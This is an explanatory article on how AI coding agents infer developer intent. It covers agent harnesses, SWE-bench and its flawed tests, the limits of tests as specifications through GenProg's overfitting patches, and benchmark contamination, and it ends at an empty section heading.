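# Specification inference and developer intent in AI coding agents

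## What do coding agents do, and what is a specification?

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop, with tools that let it read, edit and execute code. Developers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to fix bugs, add features and keep old software working. Five coding agents opened more than 456,000 pull requests over six months, according to a count cited in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026). A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject.

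An agent usually starts from a short written request that rarely contains everything the developer wants. *Intent* is what the developer or user wants the software to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *specification* is any statement of intended behaviour, from a sentence to a logical formula. *Specification inference* means working out the intended behaviour from the available evidence, including the request, the code, the tests and the project's records. *Agentic AI for Software* (Roychoudhury, 2025) equates it with deciphering what the developer meant.

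### Model, harness and agent

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test, and it keeps no memory between calls. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its context and tools and calls it in a loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) states that a harness needs at least memory, to carry information between calls, and tools, to act on the environment. Practitioners use the formula agent = model + harness, which Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) repeat in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*.

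The harness sends the model general instructions, a description of the tools and the developer's request. The model replies with a little reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to run the tests. The harness executes the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or until the harness stops the run at a limit on cost or length.

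The harness matters more than its supporting role suggests. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model solved 18% of 300 repair tasks with a harness whose search and editing commands were designed for language models, and 11% with only an ordinary command line. Scores on repair tasks are now much higher, but the harness still affects them. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a public leaderboard built on 500 repair tasks, lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in a minimal harness and 76.4% in Codex. The average run took about seven minutes in the minimal harness and under two in Codex.

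Adding to a harness does not always make an agent more successful. Ben Sghaier and colleagues held the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 tasks. They found no significant improvement in the share of bugs fixed, though later releases used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls. So when an agent fails in an experiment, the failure can't be attributed to the model or the harness alone until someone varies one and holds the other fixed.

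### One task from issue to patch

Maintenance work often begins with an *issue*, a written request for a bug fix, feature or other change in a software project. Yang and colleagues published the full record of their agent working on an issue in Requests, a Python library for communicating with web servers. The agent used GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, but agents still go through much the same steps.

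Every web request names a method, such as GET. Python can store that word as text or as raw bytes, and it displays the bytes as `b'GET'`. A second program was passing the method to Requests as bytes. Requests converted it to text by copying the display form, including the `b` and the quotation marks. Because no such method exists, the server returned "404 Not Found". The person who reported this was not sure which program was at fault, and suggested that the problem would go away if Requests could handle bytes.

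The agent first searched for `sessions.py`, a file the reporter had named. The search returned two copies, and the agent ignored the one in a build directory as a probable by-product. The file had 671 lines and the harness displayed 100 at a time, so the agent searched the file for the faulty conversion and found it on line 428. Just above that line, it inserted a check that decodes the method to plain text if it is bytes. Then it wrote a short script that sent a request with a bytes method, ran it, and got back "200 OK". It deleted the script and submitted its *patch*, a set of code edits offered as the answer to an issue.

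The patch was right, in that it passed tests the agent had not seen. But the agent wrote its script only after making the edit, so it never saw the bug happen, although its instructions recommended reproducing the bug first. It also wrote its own logic for the fix, while the project's developers had called a helper function that behaves identically and that `sessions.py` already imported. Yang and colleagues count this as a weakness because duplicated logic makes code harder to maintain. Nobody had asked for reuse in the issue, but most maintainers would want it.

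The reporter had left open whether Requests was the right place for the fix. The agent had nobody to ask, so it guessed at this too, and its guess happened to match what the maintainers did.

### How SWE-bench decides whether an issue is resolved

The Requests task comes from SWE-bench, the benchmark behind much of the research on coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept pull requests that the maintainers had accepted and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after the human fix and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests depended on the names of functions introduced by the fix, since even a human developer might have no way to guess those names from the issue.

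For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It does not see the tests that came with the human fix. After the agent submits a patch, the benchmark's software applies it to the old code, adds the hidden tests and runs them. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it check whether the patch solves the problem in the issue. Tests that passed both before and after check whether the patch has broken something that used to work. The agent gets credit for resolving the issue only if every test in both groups passes. Its patch need not resemble the human one.

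Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) lists underspecified issues, misleading tests and fragile test environments among the defects. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. Three professional developers vetted each task for a clear specification and valid tests.

Agents now resolve almost all of these fully stated tasks. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI reported that Claude Opus 5 resolved 97% of them. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested resolved 1.96% of the full set, without an agent's loop or tools.

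### Forms of specification

Every SWE-bench task contains two specifications of the same change: an issue written in prose and a set of tests written in code. The agent sees the issue but not the tests, which determine its score. It succeeds when the behaviour it infers from the issue satisfies the tests.

Forms of specification differ in precision and coverage. Precision is how sharply a statement separates right behaviour from wrong. Coverage is the share of the program's possible situations that the statement applies to. For example, a shop owner might ask an agent to "round prices to whole numbers".

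| Form | For the rounding request | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Round prices to whole numbers" | Vague: 2.5 may become 2 or 3 | Every price |
| Example | "2.4 should become 2" | Exact | One price |
| Test | Code that runs the program on 2.4 and checks for 2 | Exact, and a machine can check it | One price |
| Formal condition | For every price *p*, the result *r* is a whole number with *r* − 0.5 ≤ *p* < *r* + 0.5 | Exact: 2.5 becomes 3 | Every price |

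The owner's sentence applies to every price in the shop but doesn't specify how to round a price halfway between two whole numbers. One common convention rounds halves up, so 2.5 becomes 3. Another, which Python's built-in rounding function uses, rounds them to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. An agent that uses the built-in function has therefore chosen a convention, though its output may not show that there was a choice.

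Programs following either convention would pass a test that 2.4 becomes 2. They would also pass a thousand more tests on prices like 7.1 and 12.8, because the conventions differ only at the halves. A test that 2.5 becomes 3 does separate them. If the owner had wanted 2.5 to become 2, one test would not have been enough, because a third convention, rounding halves down, also gives 2. Only a price like 3.5 distinguishes that convention from rounding to even. A test is useful here exactly when two readings give different results for its input, and someone has to notice that there are two readings before they can write such a test.

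The formal condition in the table settles all of this. For a price of 2.5, it allows the result 3, because 2.5 ≤ 2.5 < 3.5, but not 2, because 2.5 is not less than 2.5. A formal condition can still be incomplete, though. The condition "*r* is a whole number and differs from *p* by at most 0.5" is also formal and covers every price, but it allows both 2 and 3 for a price of 2.5. A specification can also be exact and complete but incorrect, as the condition in the table would be if the owner's accountant rounds halves to even, because 2.5 should then become 2.

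Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, orders the machine-checkable forms in a similar way, from partial to complete. Tests are at the partial end. Assertions come next, which are conditions written into the program that the computer checks each time that part of the code runs. They are followed by logical conditions that a separate program, a verifier, tries to prove for all possible inputs. Specialised languages are at the complete end, where the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the code from it. Lahiri separates the specification, which describes what the code should do, from verification, which checks that the code does it. Tests check finitely many inputs and a proof covers all of them, but somebody must first supply the right specification for either.

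Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. In the paper's example, a user asks for duplicates to be removed from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. Another might drop every number that appears twice and return 1, 3, 4. Both programs run without error, and both are reasonable interpretations of the request.

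### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory requests

An *underspecified request* leaves out, blurs or contradicts something needed to do the task as intended. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, sort these defects into three kinds, which they put into 300 otherwise complete programming and database tasks:

- Missing information: the code must fall back on some value when it cannot read its input, and the request does not give the value.
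- Ambiguous request: a query must cover "countries in the Middle East", and people draw that list differently.
- Contradictory information: one requirement gives administrators a special privilege, and guidance from another source denies it.

The rounding request is ambiguous. If the owner had instead asked the agent to "apply the usual discount" and no record gave the percentage, the request would be incomplete.

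Of the 1,131 gaps in the benchmark, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. These shares reflect how the designers assembled the dataset and are not an estimate of how often each kind occurs in real requests. The kinds also differ in when an agent can notice them. Two conflicting statements often both appear in the request, so an agent that reads it carefully can find them before starting work. An agent tends to notice a missing value only after opening the relevant code or data and finding that it needs one.

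The designers also required that the materials the agent could search not contain the answer to any gap. This allows a clean test of asking questions, but in everyday maintenance the agent can often find evidence in the existing code. If the shop's invoicing code already rounds halves up, an agent that reads it has good evidence about how the owner wants prices rounded, even though the request is still as ambiguous as before.

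## Why is working out intent called the core problem of maintenance and repair?

In August 2025 Roychoudhury, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, described deciphering and clarifying developer intent as the "core difficulty" of software engineering. He has a stake in the idea because he helped build AutoCodeRover, an agent designed around it, and advises SonarSource, which acquired the agent. But his argument does not depend on how well any one agent works.

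### From a bug to a standard of correctness

Repairing a program means replacing wrong behaviour with right behaviour, which requires a standard for telling the two apart. Long before language models, researchers trying to automate repair used a set of tests as that standard. However, a patch could pass those tests and still fail on most other inputs. Roychoudhury concludes from this work that a repair tool has to generalise from the tests to the behaviour the developer wants.

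Someone working from an issue has even less information about what the code should do, because the standard is a prose description and usually no good test exists to check the fix. *SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024) explains that tests are lacking because issues arise in programs that already pass their tests. So before editing, a human engineer works out what the code should do and whether it does that. Roychoudhury calls this "implicit intent inference" and argues that an agent must do it too. In his view, the agent should also analyse the structure of the program, because an engineer's tools, such as a command line and a web browser, are not enough to infer intent.

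That last step is the weakest part of the argument. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-5.5 resolved most tasks with a minimal harness, which suggests that many repairs do not need elaborate tools. This result does not contradict the rest of the argument, since a model may infer intent by reading the code.

### Why existing code makes it harder

A programmer writing a new program can often choose how to handle whatever the request leaves open. In maintenance, the program already does something in every case, and other code may rely on that behavior.

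Ruan and colleagues discuss an issue from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user reported that a function for comparing two groupings of the same data crashed when the labels were letters, such as "a" and "b", stored in a general-purpose format. The same code had worked in an earlier version. Ruan and colleagues traced the crash to `check_array`, a function that validates input data, which tried to convert everything in that format to numbers and failed on the letters.

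The user had described what the library should do, but the issue did not specify what `check_array` should do with letters. It could leave them alone, or it could keep converting them and the comparison function could avoid the conversion. Either fix would satisfy the user, but the two would affect other code that calls `check_array` differently. *Agentic AI Software Engineer* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a detailed prompt can often capture what a whole system is for, but the intent of its individual functions is missing.

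Existing behaviour may also be deliberate. According to a comment in `check_array`, input in this format should become a number, so somebody wanted the conversion for at least some data. The engineer has to decide how much of the conversion is the bug and how much is a requirement the fix must preserve. Similarly, the shop's price-rounding program may turn 2.5 into 2. The code could be identical whether the accountant asked for that or a programmer used Python's built-in function without thinking about halves.

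According to *The Specification Spectrum*, an undated essay, developers who write code by hand form a mental specification as they go. Whoever maintains the code later doesn't have that specification and has to reconstruct it from what is left.

### Where intent can be found

| Source | What it offers | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | The symptom and what the reporter expected | What each function should do, and whether the maintainers agree with the reporter |
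| Code structure | What the program does now, and the project's habits | Whether a behaviour is deliberate |
| Tests | Exact results for chosen inputs | All other inputs, and the rule behind the results |
| History of changes | What each change was for | Why the project needed it, and which options the developers rejected |
| Documentation and comments | General rules and special cases | The reasons for them, and recent changes |
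| People's memory | Reasons, priorities and unwritten rules | Whatever people have forgotten or took with them when they left |

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, measured how much of the reasoning behind code changes is written down. They took 63 changes from five open-source Java projects and collected the issues, pull requests, review comments, code comments and commit messages (the notes developers attach to recorded changes). Two annotators read 2,602 sentences and found the goal of the change in 61 of the 63 cases, but the need behind it in only 34. They found alternatives the developers had considered in nine cases, and constraints on how to make the change in none.

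The information that did survive was scattered across commit messages, code comments and issues. Commit messages gave the goal of 60 changes and the need for ten. Of 68 sets of code comments, three contained any reasoning about the change. The commit message for one change to OkHttp, a Java library for web requests, was "Dropping ALPN support", with no reason given. ALPN lets a program and a server agree on a protocol. A code comment mentioned a bug in Android 4.4, two issues described the resulting crashes, and one of those issues listed workarounds the developers had considered. A maintainer who read only the commit message could restore ALPN and bring the crashes back.

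Sun and colleagues left out very large changes and did not search chat logs or mailing lists, so some of the missing reasons may be written down elsewhere. An agent working from the repository would not see those either.

Because each source is partial, an agent does better with several. *BRIEF* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that combines documentation, failing tests and surrounding code into a written repair plan before an agent edits anything. With the model GPT-6-Luna, the agent correctly repaired 256 of 835 Java bugs. The number fell to 113 without the documentation, 91 without the surrounding code and 82 without the failing tests. Part of each drop may be because the tool was designed to use all three. The bugs also came with tests that exposed them, which someone starting from a new issue seldom has.

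An agent may also fail to look for information it needs because it does not realise that anything is missing. *PRAXIS* (2026) makes this point about the unwritten knowledge of specialised fields.

### Brooks on deciding what to build

The idea that intent is the hard part is much older than coding agents. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single invention would make programming ten times more productive within a decade. He separated the essential work of shaping a program's concepts from the accidental work of expressing them in a programming language and getting them to run. Eliminating all the accidental work would make programming ten times faster only if it took up nine tenths of the total effort, and Brooks doubted that the share was so high.

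He wrote that the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He thought the hardest single part of the job was deciding precisely what to build, partly because clients usually do not know which questions they have to answer. He did not expect mathematical proof to remove the difficulty, because even a perfect proof only establishes that a program meets its specification.

Coding agents have made the "saying" much easier, so on Brooks's account a larger share of the remaining difficulty should lie in the deciding. But his essential work includes design and testing as well as working out intent, and he attributed much of the difficulty to complexity, because a large program can be in more states than anyone can list. A developer who knew exactly what they wanted would still face that complexity. Brooks also based his judgement on experience of people building systems, and he did not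 measure how much of the difficulty came from each part.

### Naur on what documents leave out

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, with the code and documents as by-products. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of an activity can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with the theory of a program know how its parts correspond to the world outside, why each part is as it is, and how to change the program to meet a new demand.

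His main example is a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the full code, extensive design documents and group A's advice. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler, although the documents discussed them at length. These additions would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

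Naur's second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage, and they relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and training, yet regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could easily solve. Two cases are weak evidence for a general law, and Naur limited his conclusion to certain kinds of large programs.

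Naur went further and called rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone "strictly impossible". To fit a new demand into a program, someone has to see how it resembles what the program already does. Naur held that such resemblances can't be reduced to rules, just as resemblances between faces or tunes can't. If he is right, an agent that has only the project's texts can at best form its own theory, and its patches will tend to conflict with the developers' design. The agent that fixed the Requests bug did this on a small scale when it wrote new logic instead of calling the existing helper function. In *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, Burke (2026) concludes from Naur's view that the programmer alone must hold the theory, because a model does not learn during a session.

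The strongest reply to Naur starts with face recognition, which neural networks learn from examples even though nobody has written down adequate rules for it. A machine may therefore be able to acquire knowledge that people cannot state as rules. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, adds that agents' logs show them forming, testing and revising hypotheses about a codebase. Agents can also run the program as well as read it. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, reverses Naur's view, arguing that because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory has to be stored outside them, mainly in the code, where anyone can inspect and execute it.

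This reply works well for how a program behaves and how its parts fit together, but less well for the reasons behind them. Monperrus concedes that goals, values and the reasons for a choice cannot be executed, and says they belong in comments and documentation, where Sun and colleagues seldom found them. If nobody recorded why the shop rounds 2.5 to 2, an agent can guess a plausible reason but cannot confirm it from the files. Goedecke accepts that agents must rebuild their theory in every session, and he rejects about 80% of what his agents produce because it does not fit his understanding of the system.

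Naur also allowed that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct outward behaviour. The theory matters for choosing a way that keeps the program easy to change later. An agent without the theory could fix bug after bug correctly, pass every test, and still leave the code in the state of that compiler after ten years.

### Necessary for repair, or the main cause of failure?

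These arguments give good reasons to believe that a correct repair depends on intent, but it doesn't follow that agents fail mainly because they get the intent wrong.

The first claim is nearly true by definition, because a correct patch is one that makes the program behave as the developer wants. An agent that infers the wrong specification will produce what *Project Prometheus* (2026) calls "a correct implementation of a wrong requirement". Strictly, though, only the patch has to match the intent, and an agent can achieve that by luck, as the Requests agent did when it guessed where the fix belonged.

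The second claim is about how often each cause makes agents fail. If the Requests agent had edited the copy of the file in the build directory, it would have failed even if it understood perfectly what everyone wanted. Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks, ten because it misread the intent and 90 because of slips like this one. Understanding intent is still necessary for every repair, but inferring it perfectly would prevent at most ten of those failures.

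Telling the two kinds of failure apart in real data is hard. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, a checking step accepted the written plans for 813 of the 835 bugs, and the agent correctly repaired 256 of those. The other 557 look like cases where the agent had a correct plan but failed to carry it out. But the same model wrote and checked the plans, so it may have accepted plans that misread the intent. The agent repaired 127 bugs when it received the raw evidence and 216 when it received the same evidence as an unchecked plan, which seems to suggest that intent is the main problem. But a plan also lists the places to edit and whether to add, remove or change code, so the gain reflects both a clearer statement of intent and help in carrying it out. To separate the two, researchers would have to give an agent a statement of intent they know to be right, with no hints about the fix, and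 count the remaining failures.

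## Why can tests not stand in for what the developer wants?

Tests are a convenient standard of correctness because a computer can check a patch against them without human judgement. Early repair tools that relied on tests took a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which failed, and searched for an edit that made every test pass, which counted as a repair.

### Repair by trial and error

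GenProg was a prominent tool of this kind. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tried it on 105 faults in eight open-source C programs, including the PHP programming language and the image library libtiff. They found the faults by searching each project's history for changes that made the program pass tests it had failed before. Jimenez and colleagues later used much the same criterion to build SWE-bench.

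GenProg uses a method called generate-and-validate: it generates many candidate edits and validates each one by running the tests. It works in four steps.

1. It records which statements each test executes. A statement that only failing tests execute gets a weight of 1, any other executed statement gets 0.1, and a statement that no test reaches gets 0.
2. It picks statements at random according to these weights. It deletes the chosen statement, replaces it, or inserts another one before it. All new code is copied from elsewhere in the same program.
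3. It scores each edited program by the tests it passes. The tests that exposed the fault count double.
4. It keeps the candidates with the best scores, combines and changes them again, and repeats until one passes every test or time runs out.

The tests are this procedure's only guide to what the program should do. Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the 105 faults, at an average computing cost of $7.32 per repair.

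### What the patches actually did

Three years later, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) reran GenProg's patches and analysed what each one did to its program.

| GenProg's patches | Patches | Faults covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Give the right output on the tests | 110 | 18 |
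| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Most of the drop from 414 to 110 came from errors in the testing scripts. Of the 78 scripts for libtiff, 73 checked only that the program finished without reporting an error and did not check the image it produced. The script for testing PHP was written in PHP and ran on the patched copy of the language, so a patch could crash the script that was supposed to check it. GenProg counted some of these crashes as passes.

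Better scripts would have caught those patches. The drop from 110 to 5 matters more here, because the 110 patches did give the right output on every test. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of them were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made all the tests pass. For example, libtiff contained a badly written check against integer overflow, an error in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. One test wrongly triggered the check, and no test covered a case where it should have triggered. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

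Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much GenProg gained from its more elaborate edits. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 faults, and correct patches for three. GenProg had found passing patches for 18 faults and correct patches for two.

They also tried giving GenProg better tests. They fixed the scripts, added a test to expose each incorrect patch, and ran GenProg again on the faults it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. The stronger tests stopped the wrong patches but didn't lead GenProg to correct ones, partly because it could not write most of them. A later tool that allowed a wider range of edits had correct patches in its search space for 20 of the 105 faults, and only three of those patches were in GenProg's search space. GenProg's record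 therefore shows that weak tests let bad patches through, but it is not a reliable measure of how much weak tests would affect a capable programmer.

Qi and colleagues also noticed that for 36 of the 105 "faults", the developers had deliberately changed what the program should do and updated the tests to match. A tool that has only a failing test to work from cannot tell whether the program has a bug or the developers changed what they wanted it to do.

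### An age check with two repairs

An *overfitting patch* passes the given tests but does not behave as intended in other cases. Suppose the shop's website sells some goods only to adults, and accepts a buyer if `age > 18`. The owner wants to accept 18-year-olds too, and the tests cover ages 17, 18 and 30.

| Age | What the owner wants | `age > 18` (now) | `age >= 18` | `age != 17` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
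| 17 (tested) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 18 (tested) | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| 30 (tested) | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 10 (not tested) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

The conditions "at least 18" and "not equal to 17" both pass all three tests, but the second would allow a sale to a ten-year-old. Without the test for 17, a tool could delete the age check and still pass, as happened with the overflow check in libtiff.

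Adding a test for age 10 rules out the condition "age is not 17", but not "age is neither 17 nor 10". However many tests there are, someone can write a program that looks up the right answer for each tested input and does anything with the rest. People find such a program absurd because they know what an age limit is for, but the tests don't contain that knowledge.

Sometimes people do not know the right answer either. A buyer who enters an age of 150 has probably made a typing error, but the owner may never have considered whether the website should accept it. More tests record more of the owner's intent, but someone has to work out that intent before anyone can write the tests.

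In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues tested for overfitting directly by keeping some tests back. They collected 998 faulty student versions of six small programs assigned in an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to exercise every branch of a model solution. A repair tool worked with one set, and the researchers judged its patches with the other.

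GenProg and a related tool, TrpAutoRepair, often broke behaviour that the tests they used did not cover. Test suites that covered less of the program led to more overfitting. When a program already passed most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair often made it worse.

The students also overfitted, and neither tool did significantly better than they did. The students had the written requirements, but the course software also told them how many tests they were passing, and their grade depended on that number. Having a clear statement of intent did not stop them from fitting their programs to the tests. These were beginners working on programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional developers.

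### Inferring a condition from the tests

The next generation of tools tried to work out what the faulty code should compute before writing a patch. Roychoudhury, who helped build both of the tools described here, regards this as an early form of intent inference. Nguyen, Qi and colleagues (2013), in *SemFix*, used symbolic execution, which means running a program with a symbol in place of an actual value and recording what must be true of the symbol for the program to take each path. On the age check, SemFix would work like this:

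1. **Find the suspect.** It ranks statements by how many failing and passing tests execute them, and starts with the most suspicious. Suppose this is the condition `age > 18`.
2. **Replace it with a symbol.** The program now accepts the buyer if X is true and refuses if X is false.
3. **Run the tests.** For each test, it runs the program normally up to X and then follows both branches. At age 17 the expected answer is "refuse", which only the false branch gives.
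4. **Collect the constraints.** X must be false at age 17, and true at 18 and 30.
5. **Build an expression.** A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for an expression that meets all three constraints. SemFix first allows only constants, and neither "always true" nor "always false" works. It then allows comparisons, and `age >= 18` is one solution.

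`age != 17` is also a solution. SemFix tries simple expressions before complex ones, but it treats "at least" and "not equal to" as equally simple, so the result for the customer depends on which solution the solver happens to return.

Nguyen and colleagues use an example that turns out better, taken from software that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The program computes a number called `bias` and returns 1 if it is greater than `down_sep`, and 0 otherwise. In one branch, `bias` should be `up_sep + 100`, but the programmer wrote `down_sep`. Three tests reach the faulty line, and each constrains the value `bias` should have there.

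| `up_sep` | `down_sep` | Expected result | Constraint on `bias` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 110 | 1 | Greater than 110 |
| −20 | 60 | 1 | Greater than 60 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | At most 100 |

The first two tests fail in the original program. Alone, they would allow a silly repair that always sets `bias` to 111. The third test rules out every constant, because no number is both greater than 110 and at most 100. SemFix then allows one addition and finds `up_sep + 100`.

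If the repair is `up_sep` plus some whole number *c*, only *c* = 100 passes the tests. The first test requires 11 + *c* > 110, so *c* is at least 100. The third requires 0 + *c* ≤ 100, so *c* is at most 100. But this precision depends on the chosen inputs. If `up_sep` had been −50 in the third test, any *c* from 100 to 150 would have passed.

SemFix uses tests that specify only the result of the whole program to infer what a single line must compute. It then extends that line's behaviour to untested inputs by preferring simple expressions. This preference is a guess about how programmers write code, so the line may behave incorrectly on those inputs if the guess is wrong.

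SemFix found repairs for 48 of 90 faulty versions of small programs when given 50 tests for each program, and GenProg found repairs for 16. With only ten tests, SemFix found repairs for 56 and GenProg for 35. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that some repairs based on few tests would fail other tests. They say this weakness is inherent in any repair method that relies on tests.

*Angelix*, by Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, extended the method to larger programs and to faults in several places at once. It replaces several suspect expressions with symbols. For each test, it finds values that these expressions could return to make the test pass, called angelic values, and records the program's variables at the point where each expression is evaluated. It then builds new expressions that return the angelic values when given the recorded variable values. If there are several solutions,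 it prefers the one closest to the original code.

This preference helps with the age check. Changing `age > 18` to `age >= 18` replaces only the operator, while `age != 17` replaces both the operator and the number, so Angelix should choose the first, which is the repair the owner wants. It can do so because the faulty code provides evidence that the tests lack, assuming the programmer got it nearly right.

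A faulty condition in libtiff required an image to have more than one strip of data, and the developers fixed it by changing the 1 to a 2. The repair tool Angelix made the same change. A rival tool, SPR, disabled the code under that condition by adding a clause that is always false. Both tools' patches passed the tests.

Angelix repaired 28 of the 82 faults in the main experiment, and 10 of those repairs behaved the same as the developers' own. SPR repaired 31, of which 11 matched the developers'. Staying close to the original code halved the share of repairs that deleted functionality, from 42% with SPR to 21% with Angelix, but the share that matched the developers' repairs barely differed. Some of the other repairs might still have been acceptable, because the researchers counted a repair as correct only if it behaved the same as the developers' fix.

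### Tests that demand what nobody stated

An agent working on SWE-bench cannot fit its patch to the tests as GenProg did, because the tests are hidden. But a wrong patch can still pass if the tests check too little, as the three age tests did, and a correct patch can fail if they check for details that nobody stated. If a hidden test checked that the website refused buyers with the words "You must be 18 or over", a correct age check with a different message would fail.

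OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports how often 93 professional developers found problems of this kind in 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings on each question and discarded any task that scored 2 or more on either.

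By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. Together with some other defects, these problems eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. The figures are probably too high, since a single pessimistic reviewer was enough to remove a task. OpenAI accepted this because it wanted to be confident in the remaining tasks, from which it took the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

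One of the faulty tasks came from scikit-learn. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the hidden test required a warning that the setting was deprecated, meaning that the developers planned to remove it. The warning also had to match the exact wording the developers had chosen after the user posted the issue, in a discussion the agent could not see.

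This is an unfair way to test an agent, but the tests mostly match what the maintainers wanted. They had decided to retire the setting, so an agent that made `copy` work would have disappointed them in real life too. The tests contained more of their intent than the issue did, and the agent had to meet that intent without seeing the tests or asking the maintainers.

Removing such tasks raised the best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from choosing easier tasks. Faults in the tasks had caused some of the model's earlier failures.

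Reviewers had to rate whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that were too easy to pass only in an optional comment box.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified still contained some unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the issue.

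In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced a particular implementation. One issue in the code-checking tool pylint was a request for diagrams to take account of Python's type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. If a patch had no function with that name, the tests crashed before checking any diagrams. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks like this when they built SWE-bench, and three reviewers had later approved this one.

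In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not mention. One issue in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that a function missed one solution to a type of equation. The developers fixed three issues with that function in a single pull request, and their tests covered all three, but the agent was told about only one. OpenAI found that models often made the fix they were asked for but failed the tests for the other two.

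These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model found difficult. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least about 16% of the full 500 are flawed. The research group Epoch AI had estimated only 5–10%, partly because maintainers had merged all the original fixes. Merging is good evidence that the maintainers wanted each fix, but it does not show that the issue described what they wanted.

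OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. The tests for one task in the web framework Django required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, and the model added it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or the exact issue text for some tasks.

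Contamination changes what high scores on this benchmark mean. Vals AI reports a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5, so the model failed only about 15 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found to be seriously flawed. Some of those tasks may be fairer than the engineers thought, since an agent can guess some unstated details from a project's conventions. Still, memory is a likely explanation for many of the passes, and a model that remembers the developers' solution can pass without inferring what they wanted.

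### The same problems in SWE-Bench Pro

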